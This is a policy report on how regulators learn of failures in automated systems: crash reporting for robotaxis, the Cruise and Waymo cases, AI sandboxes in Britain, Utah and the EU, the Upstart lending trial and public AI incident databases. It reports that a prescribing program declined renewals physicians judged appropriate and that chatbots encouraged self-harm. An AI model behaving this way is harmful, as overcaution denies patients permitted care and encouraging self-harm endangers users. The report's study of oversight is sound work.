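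NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current deadlines.

| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser crash with damage above $1,000, or in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
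| Minor damage after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when a company receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, even if the company has not verified it. This gets information to the regulator while the evidence is fresh and avoids the weakness in the FDA's drug-trial rule, under which the 15 days start only after the sponsor has decided that a case qualifies.

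An amendment that took effect in June 2025 removed the order's one-day deadline for the most urgent crashes, added the $1,000 threshold and ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report. These and other changes cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA reasons that, in its experience of thousands of reports, minor bumps seldom lead to further action. That experience is a better basis for a threshold than most regulators have. The drawback of ending the empty monthly reports is that a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

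NHTSA received fourteen comments on the order in 2026. Most supported keeping it, but several asked for additions, including reports of near misses, total mileage and independent checks on what companies report. Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who raised questions about public access to the data or its accuracy. NHTSA refused all the requested additions for now. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" that was not meant to produce scorecards, and said it could ask for mileage once it had opened an investigation.

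The case for waiting until an investigation to collect data is weakest for mileage. A regulator needs mileage to estimate how many crashes to expect, and it needs that estimate to notice the excess that would justify an investigation. Companies already know their mileage, so reporting it would be a small burden. Raw crash counts can also mislead because companies learn of crashes in different ways. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints.

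### Crashes that led to investigations

Crash reports have led to investigations. After Pony.ai's 2021 crash, California quickly withdrew the company's permit and NHTSA opened an investigation, which ended in a recall. Only three cars were affected, and Pony.ai had already corrected the code. One report was enough because a car that switches itself off and hits a divider is clearly faulty, whatever the background crash rate.

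On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo voluntarily told NHTSA the same day, five days before it filed the compulsory report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened an investigation, and so did the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. The NTSB said the child had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

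NHTSA also says the order has informed "numerous" investigations into driver assistance. It expects about 3,700 new reports on driver assistance each year and about 5,400 on automated driving. But it doesn't give the share of reports that led to a follow-up, so nobody outside the agency can estimate what share was informative. For drug trials, Jarow and colleagues put that share at 14%.

Deaths alone would reveal risks far too slowly. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, it would take more than two and a half years to cover the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were necessary. Less severe crashes happen much more often, but they help detect risks only if companies describe them fully.

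### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In August 2023, before Cruise's worst crash and days after California allowed it to offer rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Instead of doing either, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped after the collision, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

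The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise had shown a video of it, but allegedly paused the recording before the dragging. The regulator had prompt notice of the collision, so the reporting system had worked if judged by the number of reports filed. But without the dragging, the crash looks like one that a human caused and the software handled by stopping. The dragging showed that the software had also made a dangerous decision of its own, which other cars in the fleet might repeat.

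Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

A tighter deadline or a lower threshold would not have helped, because the company controlled the recording. NHTSA argues that independent verification would delay reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. Those sources can reveal an unreported crash, but they may not show what the car did in the seconds after the impact, which raw video can show. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, asks for footage of any reportable crash from 30 seconds before contact until the car had come to rest. A recording of that length would have included the dragging. But NHTSA made this request during an investigation, and the order doesn't require companies to attach video to every report.

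Companies are also more tempted to conceal problems when an honest report could lead to the loss of their permits. The April 2026 rules may reduce that temptation. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather without taking away its permit.

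### Waymo and the school buses

Cruise left a fact out of its report, but the crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report the most serious fault known in its fleet in 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other vehicles. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way.

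Waymo explained this in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The early part of the timeline below also draws on NHTSA's opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and on a letter from the Austin school district in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet. |
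| 22 September | A Waymo car passes a stopped bus, in what the company later identifies as the first known case. On the same date a car drives around a bus in Atlanta, close to children who are getting off. |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rising rate of such events and find the fault. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. |
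| 5 November | The fix begins to reach cars. Waymo writes to the Austin school district that updates are in place. |
| 17 November | The last affected car receives the fix. |
| By early December | Austin has counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin. |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. |

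NHTSA learned of the school bus problem from television. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that in September the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo robotaxi passing a school bus. NHTSA's opening file gives "Media Reports" as the prompt for its investigation. It lists one incident from the media and none from consumers or the manufacturer. NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been other incidents.

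Waymo may have noticed the problem before the television station did. In its filing, Waymo credited its own field monitoring with finding the first case, but it gave the date of the event and not the date on which anyone at the company noticed it, so the order remains unclear. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had initially learned of each incident. That is the right question for judging a reporting system, but few reporting forms include it.

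The school district provided evidence of how widespread the problem was. Its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm, and this active surveillance didn't depend on Waymo or on a passer-by with a phone. One recording shows a Waymo car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

A crash-only threshold missed all this because the order defines a crash as a physical impact, and no car hit anyone. Austin had counted 19 violations by early December, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, 25 passes would have a 97.5% chance of causing no collision. On average, it would take about 1,000 passes to produce the first crash report, and by then a child would have been injured. Counting illegal passes reveals the fault much sooner.

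Waymo had fixed the fault within eight weeks of the first known case. The recall came three weeks later, when every affected car already had the new software. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The five violations after its letter to Austin don't quite prove it wrong, because the fix didn't reach every car until 17 November, but the later violations are harder to explain by that delay.

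### What the safety board found in Austin

The incident of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who gives advice when a car's software can't determine what to do. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

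The November fix could not have prevented this. It stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, but here the software had waited and a person gave it the wrong answer. A report that recorded only "software passed a school bus" would not have shown whether the software or a person made the error. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published them in March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the board later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the same investigation.

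Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, which is relevant to Waymo's defence. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo says that none of the incidents involved a collision and that it is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. They may well be, but checking this requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered as well as how many they passed. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in December. Even a favourable comparison would not make the incidents harmless, because a fault in shared software, unlike one driver's careless habits, can appear in thousands of cars at once.

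Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is only mildly reassuring, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it.

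### Closed freeway lanes

A similar problem appeared on freeways in 2026. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the site. On another freeway, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, and the video spread on social media.

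The federal order does not require reports of events such as a car driving smoothly into a closed lane. California's new measures probably don't either, because the car has not been immobilised, need not have braked hard and may not have malfunctioned. A police notice could cover the event if an officer was there to write one.

California's DMV nevertheless acted without waiting for a crash. On 11 November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones, but let the rest of the service continue. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls days later, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places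 where people direct traffic by hand.

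## Financial and AI sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator and the firm usually agree on what to measure for each test, whereas road-safety regulators apply one definition of a crash to every company. Sandbox measures vary because a savings app and a prescribing chatbot can fail in very different ways. But if neither the regulator nor the firm thinks of a risk when they write the test plan, the firm may never report it.

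### What firms report to Britain's financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, opened its sandbox in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains how a test works. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and agree on safeguards. Most start-ups receive a restricted licence that limits how much business they can do. Every firm also writes an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Tests run in six-month periods, during which the firm and the case officer stay in close contact. Before leaving the sandbox, the firm must send the FCA a final report on the results and its next steps.

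The FCA did not describe a standard incident form or a list of harms that every firm had to count. Its first-year measures of success were mostly commercial.

| Aim | What the FCA published |
|---|---|
| Get ideas to market | 75% of firms accepted into the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch |
| Help firms raise money | At least 40% of firms that completed a test in the first group received investment during or after it |
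| Test more products | 146 applications, 50 accepted and 41 tested; about a third of firms in the first group changed their business model significantly |
| Protect consumers | Every test followed the standard safeguards, and one firm used its exit plan because too few customers signed up |

The last row shows that safeguards were in place, but not whether any customer lost money, complained or received bad advice. The one early closure the FCA mentioned was due to weak demand.

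Some tests did reveal risks. Several firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back. The FCA saw that unpredictable delays, price swings and a shortage of exchanges limited these services, and it required many of the firms to guarantee refunds if money went missing. These findings could change a decision, even though the FCA did not say how many transfers went wrong.

In tests of robo-advice, in which software recommends financial products, qualified advisers usually checked the software's output, which was a promising way to detect errors. In one test, an adviser sat with the customer and could correct the recommendation before the customer received it, and the firm could then correct the algorithm. In another, customers got their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The FCA didn't publish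 how often advisers corrected the advice. That figure would have been very informative, because 60 corrections in 200 cases should worry a regulator much more than 2.

One savings test even had a comparison group. A large firm and a technology company offered customers a tool that suggested when to move money into savings. Those customers saved significantly more than similar customers without the tool. The firms could have used the same comparison to check whether customers with the tool also went overdrawn more often.

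### Evidence on funding and evidence on harm

The FCA's investment figure cannot show that the sandbox helped firms raise money, because promising firms might have found investors anyway. To address this, economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not, or had not yet, in a 2020 study. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital over two years, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The FCA may still have picked firms that were about to do well, but the study is reasonable evidence that the sandbox helps firms raise money.

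There is little evidence on harm. The FCA's first-year figures do not include the number of customers harmed, and investor interest is a poor substitute because a product can attract money while treating some of its users badly.

Six months is also too short to test some products. Bad pension advice, for example, may not cost the customer anything noticeable for decades. For advice, an expert's review of the recommendation is therefore more useful than waiting for complaints. A six-month test could, however, show whether one firm kept its promise to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free.

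### AI Live Testing

The FCA now runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI systems on real customers with help from the regulator and Advai, a company that tests AI. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* (January 2026) divides participation into three phases.

1. Discovery: the firm, the FCA and Advai discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
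2. Framework validation: they examine the firm's plans for testing and monitoring, and judge how well those plans address the risks from the first phase.
3. Testing and evaluation: the firm runs the system in the market and monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics. The firm and the FCA then assess the findings together.

The metrics therefore vary from firm to firm. Under the terms, the FCA "may ask" for monitoring data, a weaker requirement than Utah's monthly reports. The terms also set no deadline for reporting an incident, though firms still have their ordinary duties to the regulator. The FCA states that the scheme is exploratory and doesn't audit or certify any firm's AI, so taking part doesn't prove that a product is safe.

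The FCA named seven participants in the first group: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. They joined in October 2025 with systems for tasks such as resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight the following spring: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, UBS, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. Their tests began in April and include support for investors, detection of money laundering and payments made by AI agents.

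For several of these uses, the obvious metric is unreliable. If a bank tests software that handles complaints, a fall in complaints could mean that customers are happier or that the software is putting them off complaining. In money laundering detection, the number of alerts is little guide to their quality, as banks' suspicious activity reports have shown. The FCA would need someone independent to check a sample of closed complaints and dismissed alerts.

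Firms and other organisations raised similar problems before the scheme began. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether a system needed 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it had to match human staff or do much better. A few pointed out that firms usually evaluate models one at a time but increasingly connect them in chains, and that unlikely events with severe consequences are hard to test for. Others complained that suppliers update large models without telling the firms that use them.

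The accuracy question has no general answer because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose two systems each advise 1,000 people in debt. One makes 100 small mistakes in people's monthly budgets, while the other makes 50 mistakes, ten of which cause people to miss rent and face eviction. The second system is more accurate but probably more dangerous, so a useful metric would count serious errors separately.

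*AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) explains that the FCA tests the whole system, including human oversight and controls on its inputs and outputs, because a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it. This is sensible for debt advice, where a warning to a human adviser may prevent harm. But if four banks build on the same model, separate evaluations could miss a fault that affects all of them at once. The FCA would have to compare results across firms, which would be difficult because the metrics differ.

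The choice of firms also limits what the scheme can show. The FCA admits only firms that have mature prototypes, have already identified risks and have done some testing. Less careful firms are probably more likely to have serious failures, and they may never apply. Respondents to the consultation wanted the scheme kept separate from supervision. Separation might make participants more candid, but it would be a problem if a test revealed harm that supervisors needed to act on.

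The FCA also promised a report on good and poor practice during 2026, and has now published it as *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October. The report gives examples from AI Live Testing, the FCA's supervision and its other contact with industry. According to Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, it urges firms to focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. These examples can help other firms avoid a mistake, but they don't show how common it is.

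A full evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, later than the FCA's original target of the end of 2026. Under its terms of reference, it will judge whether the scheme met its objectives, which are largely to help firms deploy AI and to learn about the risks. The terms don't commit the FCA to publishing how many customers took part, how many failures the tests found or who noticed them first. Without that information, the evaluation could repeat the weakness of the 2017 report.

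### Upstart and the choice of comparison

An American lending trial shows how favourable figures can leave important questions unanswered. Upstart's software uses applicants' education and employment, as well as their credit records, to help banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what price. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, in which its staff said they did not intend to act against the company under the law against lending discrimination. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending and compliance. The arrangement worked much like a sandbox, though it wasn't called one.

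The agreed plan required Upstart to test whether its model gave more people access to credit than a conventional model, and whether it produced larger gaps between groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex or age. If the gaps were larger, Upstart also had to check whether people with the same predicted risk in different groups defaulted at the same rate.

In August 2019, the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model, and the average interest rate on its approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often. The comparison of minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the plan.

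These figures are good evidence that the software could widen access to credit. But comparing two models is a poor test of fairness if the older model was unequal. Suppose a conventional model approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If a new model approves 27% more people in each group, the rates become 63.5% and 38.1%. Both groups benefit, but Black applicants are still only 60% as likely as white applicants to get a loan, and the gap has grown from 20 to about 25 percentage points.

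In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested whether an applicant's college affected the price of a loan, which the published figures had not covered. It requested quotes for a hypothetical applicant and changed only the college. Over a five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid over $1,700 more.

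Averages for whole racial groups could easily hide such a difference. If 2% of Black borrowers had attended a college that added 5 percentage points to their interest rate, the average for all Black borrowers would rise by only 0.1 points. The outside test found the difference because it held everything else constant. But it covered only one invented borrower and a few colleges, so it could not show how often real applicants paid more or whether Black borrowers as a whole did worse.

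Upstart disputed the findings. It said that it tested its model for bias, shared the results with the CFPB, and offered people of every race better access to credit than conventional lenders did. Its claims were consistent with the 2019 figures, but Upstart did not answer the objection about colleges. It later stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores and changed how its model treated colleges with mostly minority students.

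In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor. In 2021 the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, by a margin large enough to need further investigation. This did not prove illegal discrimination, because a lender may be able to justify such a gap if its model predicts defaults well and a less discriminatory model would not serve the same purpose.

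The monitor therefore looked for an alternative model, and in 2022 it reported that one might narrow the gap while still predicting defaults well. Upstart objected that the alternative would be less accurate. When the monitor published its final report in March 2024, the two sides still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should be willing to lose and how to tell a real loss from statistical noise.

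The agreed metrics had thus left out at least three questions:

- How large were the racial gaps in approval, whether or not a conventional model would have had them too?
- Did the college an applicant attended change the price for otherwise identical people?
- Could a different model reduce the gaps at little cost?

The CFPB may have examined some of these privately. But in public, an advocacy group raised the problem with colleges and an outside monitor measured the racial gap, more than two years after Upstart began reporting.

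The trial also ended over a software update. The CFPB had renewed the letter in November 2020 on terms that let it review significant changes to the model. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables without waiting for that review, so it asked the CFPB to end the letter. The bureau did so that June. If a company can leave a trial whenever its obligations slow down an update, it can end the reporting just as its product changes.

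### What Utah's prescribing pilots have shown

Utah's contracts require more information about harm than the FCA published in 2017. Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy receives monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, rates of agreement with physicians, and complaints. Before the software handles a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients how to complain directly to the state. Within 30 days of the end of the trial, Doctronic must also report any harm to users and any lawsuits.

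These terms matter more because other controls are weak. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived state rules that would have kept AI from handling prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

Doctronic's first five months produced the only substantial results from the prescribing pilots so far. The software declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases and left the decision to a physician. In 31% of those cases, physicians thought it had been too cautious. That is about one in twelve of all cases, compared with one in fifteen where the first physician thought it had not been cautious enough. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that when physicians did not accept a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

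A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about six of the other nine. Nobody rechecked the 91, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, which makes the 97% figure less reassuring than it sounds. A blind second review of a random sample that included accepted renewals would avoid this bias.

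The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Neither news account gives the number of cases behind the percentages, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the percentages are. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could use the cases the software had handled too cautiously to adjust it to approve more renewals. This might spare patients a delay, but it would make the results from the first five months weaker evidence about the adjusted software. Utah's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that companies may change a tool significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

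Agreement rates and incident reports could both miss the harm that most worries some doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that patients who keep renewing a medicine without a proper assessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. No single renewal would look like an incident, and a physician who sees only the information the software gathered might approve each one. Finding this harm would require tracking patients' health over time, ideally in comparison with similar patients who renew through a clinic.

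Utah plans to collect some of that information later. In its update after three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it and Doctronic had agreed to start with core safety measures and later add health and economic outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients. Starting with safety is reasonable in a small trial, but Upstart's case shows why the first measures should include differences between groups.

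Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its letter and complained that nobody had consulted them before the trial began. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials invited the board to examine agreement rates and the number of cases sent to physicians. The state and the board have since formed a working group. This lets a second group of experts review the figures, though the board can only advise.

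### What 100 or 500 acne patients can prove

No results from Nolla Health's acne pilot are public yet. Bruce reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and check a weekly sample after that.

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious harm would rule out only rates above about 3%. For 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%. Both limits assume that Nolla hears about every serious harm.

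Only the last 400 of the 500 patients test the software alone, because they use medicine it prescribed without prior approval. For the first 100, a physician can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it, so a clean record reflects both the software and the physician. If none of the 400 is harmed, the upper limit on the software's rate of serious harm is about 0.75%. If the software seriously harmed 1 patient in 10,000, there would be a 96% chance that none of the 400 would be affected.

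Physicians' corrections are more useful at this scale. If physicians stop 5 of the first 100 prescriptions because of an allergy or a pregnancy, the state learns that such errors are common before anyone is hurt. The trial can reveal common prescribing errors fairly quickly, but it is far too small to show that rare reactions are no more frequent than usual.

Physicians detect faults more slowly once they only sample the software's decisions. If they check a random 10% and always recognise a mistake, they have about an even chance of finding a recurring fault by the seventh faulty prescription and a 95% chance by the 29th. Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ on the extent of review. Utah officials told the medical board that a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the software issued them, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. Full review would catch the first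 faulty prescription, although perhaps after the patient had collected it.

Utah is expanding its trials and the checks on them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three additions in October: Nolla's acne treatment, another prescription-refill service, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* says the state is also bringing in third-party evaluators. They could be valuable if they choose their own cases and can contact patients. If they only recalculate the companies' agreement rates, they will miss the same problems those rates miss.

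### Britain's AI Airlock, the EU and Texas

Three other schemes have different reporting terms. Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox. Texas created its own under a law that took effect in January 2026.

| Scheme | What participants report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | Results of a test plan designed around a particular regulatory problem | The MHRA's reports on the programme |
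| EU sandboxes | Progress and risks under a plan agreed with the national authority, which writes an exit report | Yearly reports or summaries that must cover incidents; exit reports only if both sides agree |
| Texas | Every quarter: performance, steps to reduce risk, and feedback from consumers and others | The state agency's annual report to the legislature |

All three provide little evidence of having found failures. The Airlock's first round relied heavily on simulations and existing data, so it could not produce much evidence about harm to patients. It was better suited to studying known problems, such as software that invents medical information or gives answers that doctors cannot check. A simulation can repeat a rare emergency hundreds of times, which a small live trial can't do, but only if someone thought to include that emergency.

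Texas's reports are quarterly, and three months is a long time to wait for news of a serious fault. Consumer feedback is also passive reporting, and a rejected applicant who never learns that AI made the decision is unlikely to complain about it.

The EU's terms are the most promising for learning about harm across many trials. Authorities can suspend a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced, and their yearly reports must include incidents and lessons as well as successes. Firms that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith remain liable for damage but avoid fines under the Act, so they have less reason to hide problems. But the yearly reports could still be vague, and under the original deadline the sandboxes did not have to open until August 2026. Spain started early and accepted 12 high-risk AI systems into a pilot in 2025, and its main public product has been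 a set of guides to complying with the law.

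## Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents cover every industry and anyone can read them, whereas crash, device and sandbox reports mostly go to an authority that oversees one industry. But no company has to report to these databases, so they depend on events that someone has already made public. Researchers often combine the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository.

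### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can send the AIID a document about an AI failure, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, but some set up keyword alerts or search for incidents in other languages.

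*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to be a specific event that harmed or nearly harmed someone or something, where the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

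Several documents can support one entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. They can list a separate event as a "variant" of the first if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a document describes a danger but no actual event, they file it separately as an "issue". Researchers at MIT use language models to classify the AIID's reports under five schemes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

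People also curate the AIAAIC repository, which covers other algorithms and automated systems as well as AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes all three databases as collections of incidents reported in the news media.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI plausibly could lead to harm) and unrelated news. The software compares articles over a rolling four-day period, so a story about a lawsuit that appears a month after the event may become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries that describe a general trend rather than a particular event.

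The AIID had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,597 on 27 July 2026. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, then removed duplicates and events without harm. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 2,872 of them from the AIID and AIAAIC. Since the AIID had about 1,600 entries, AIAAIC must have supplied more than 1,000 that the AIID lacked. Even the volunteer-run databases therefore miss many events that reached the news.

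### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

A rise in these counts can come from greater danger, wider use of AI, fuller reporting, or the way a database divides the news into entries, but news stories often treat the counts as a measure of danger. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports of AI-related incidents had risen 50% year over year.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles about general trends, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

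The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual cases; three covered safety tests, and three were general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers estimated the number of harms behind each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the general accounts.

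By contrast, they estimated from OpenAI's figures that the number of harmful conversations had increased only about 1.7-fold, while the share of conversations that were harmful had fallen. A reader using only the databases could have concluded that the harm had grown threefold, tenfold or many thousandfold.

Shares of media coverage are also hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and privacy, and tracks which are gaining or losing attention. But privacy's share could fall simply because newspapers printed more stories about deepfakes.

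### What the entries reveal about harm to children

Databases are more useful for studying what kinds of failure occur. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers independently classified the harm to the child, any wider harm to the population and the main failure behind each incident.

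The most common harms were psychological or damaged a child's dignity or reputation. They occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance or a poor choice of setting than alongside defects in the AI model. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to turn photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards tied to a victim's own account could not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, weapon-detection software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The model made an ordinary error, but nobody checked it before the police responded.

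Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children. The cases support this, but the proportions do not reliably show how useful testing is. A defect that testers found and fixed before launch would never have appeared in the news, so the databases underrepresent model defects. The researchers also agreed only moderately about which failure was to blame, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. They treat their findings about failures as provisional.

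### What companies tell their investors

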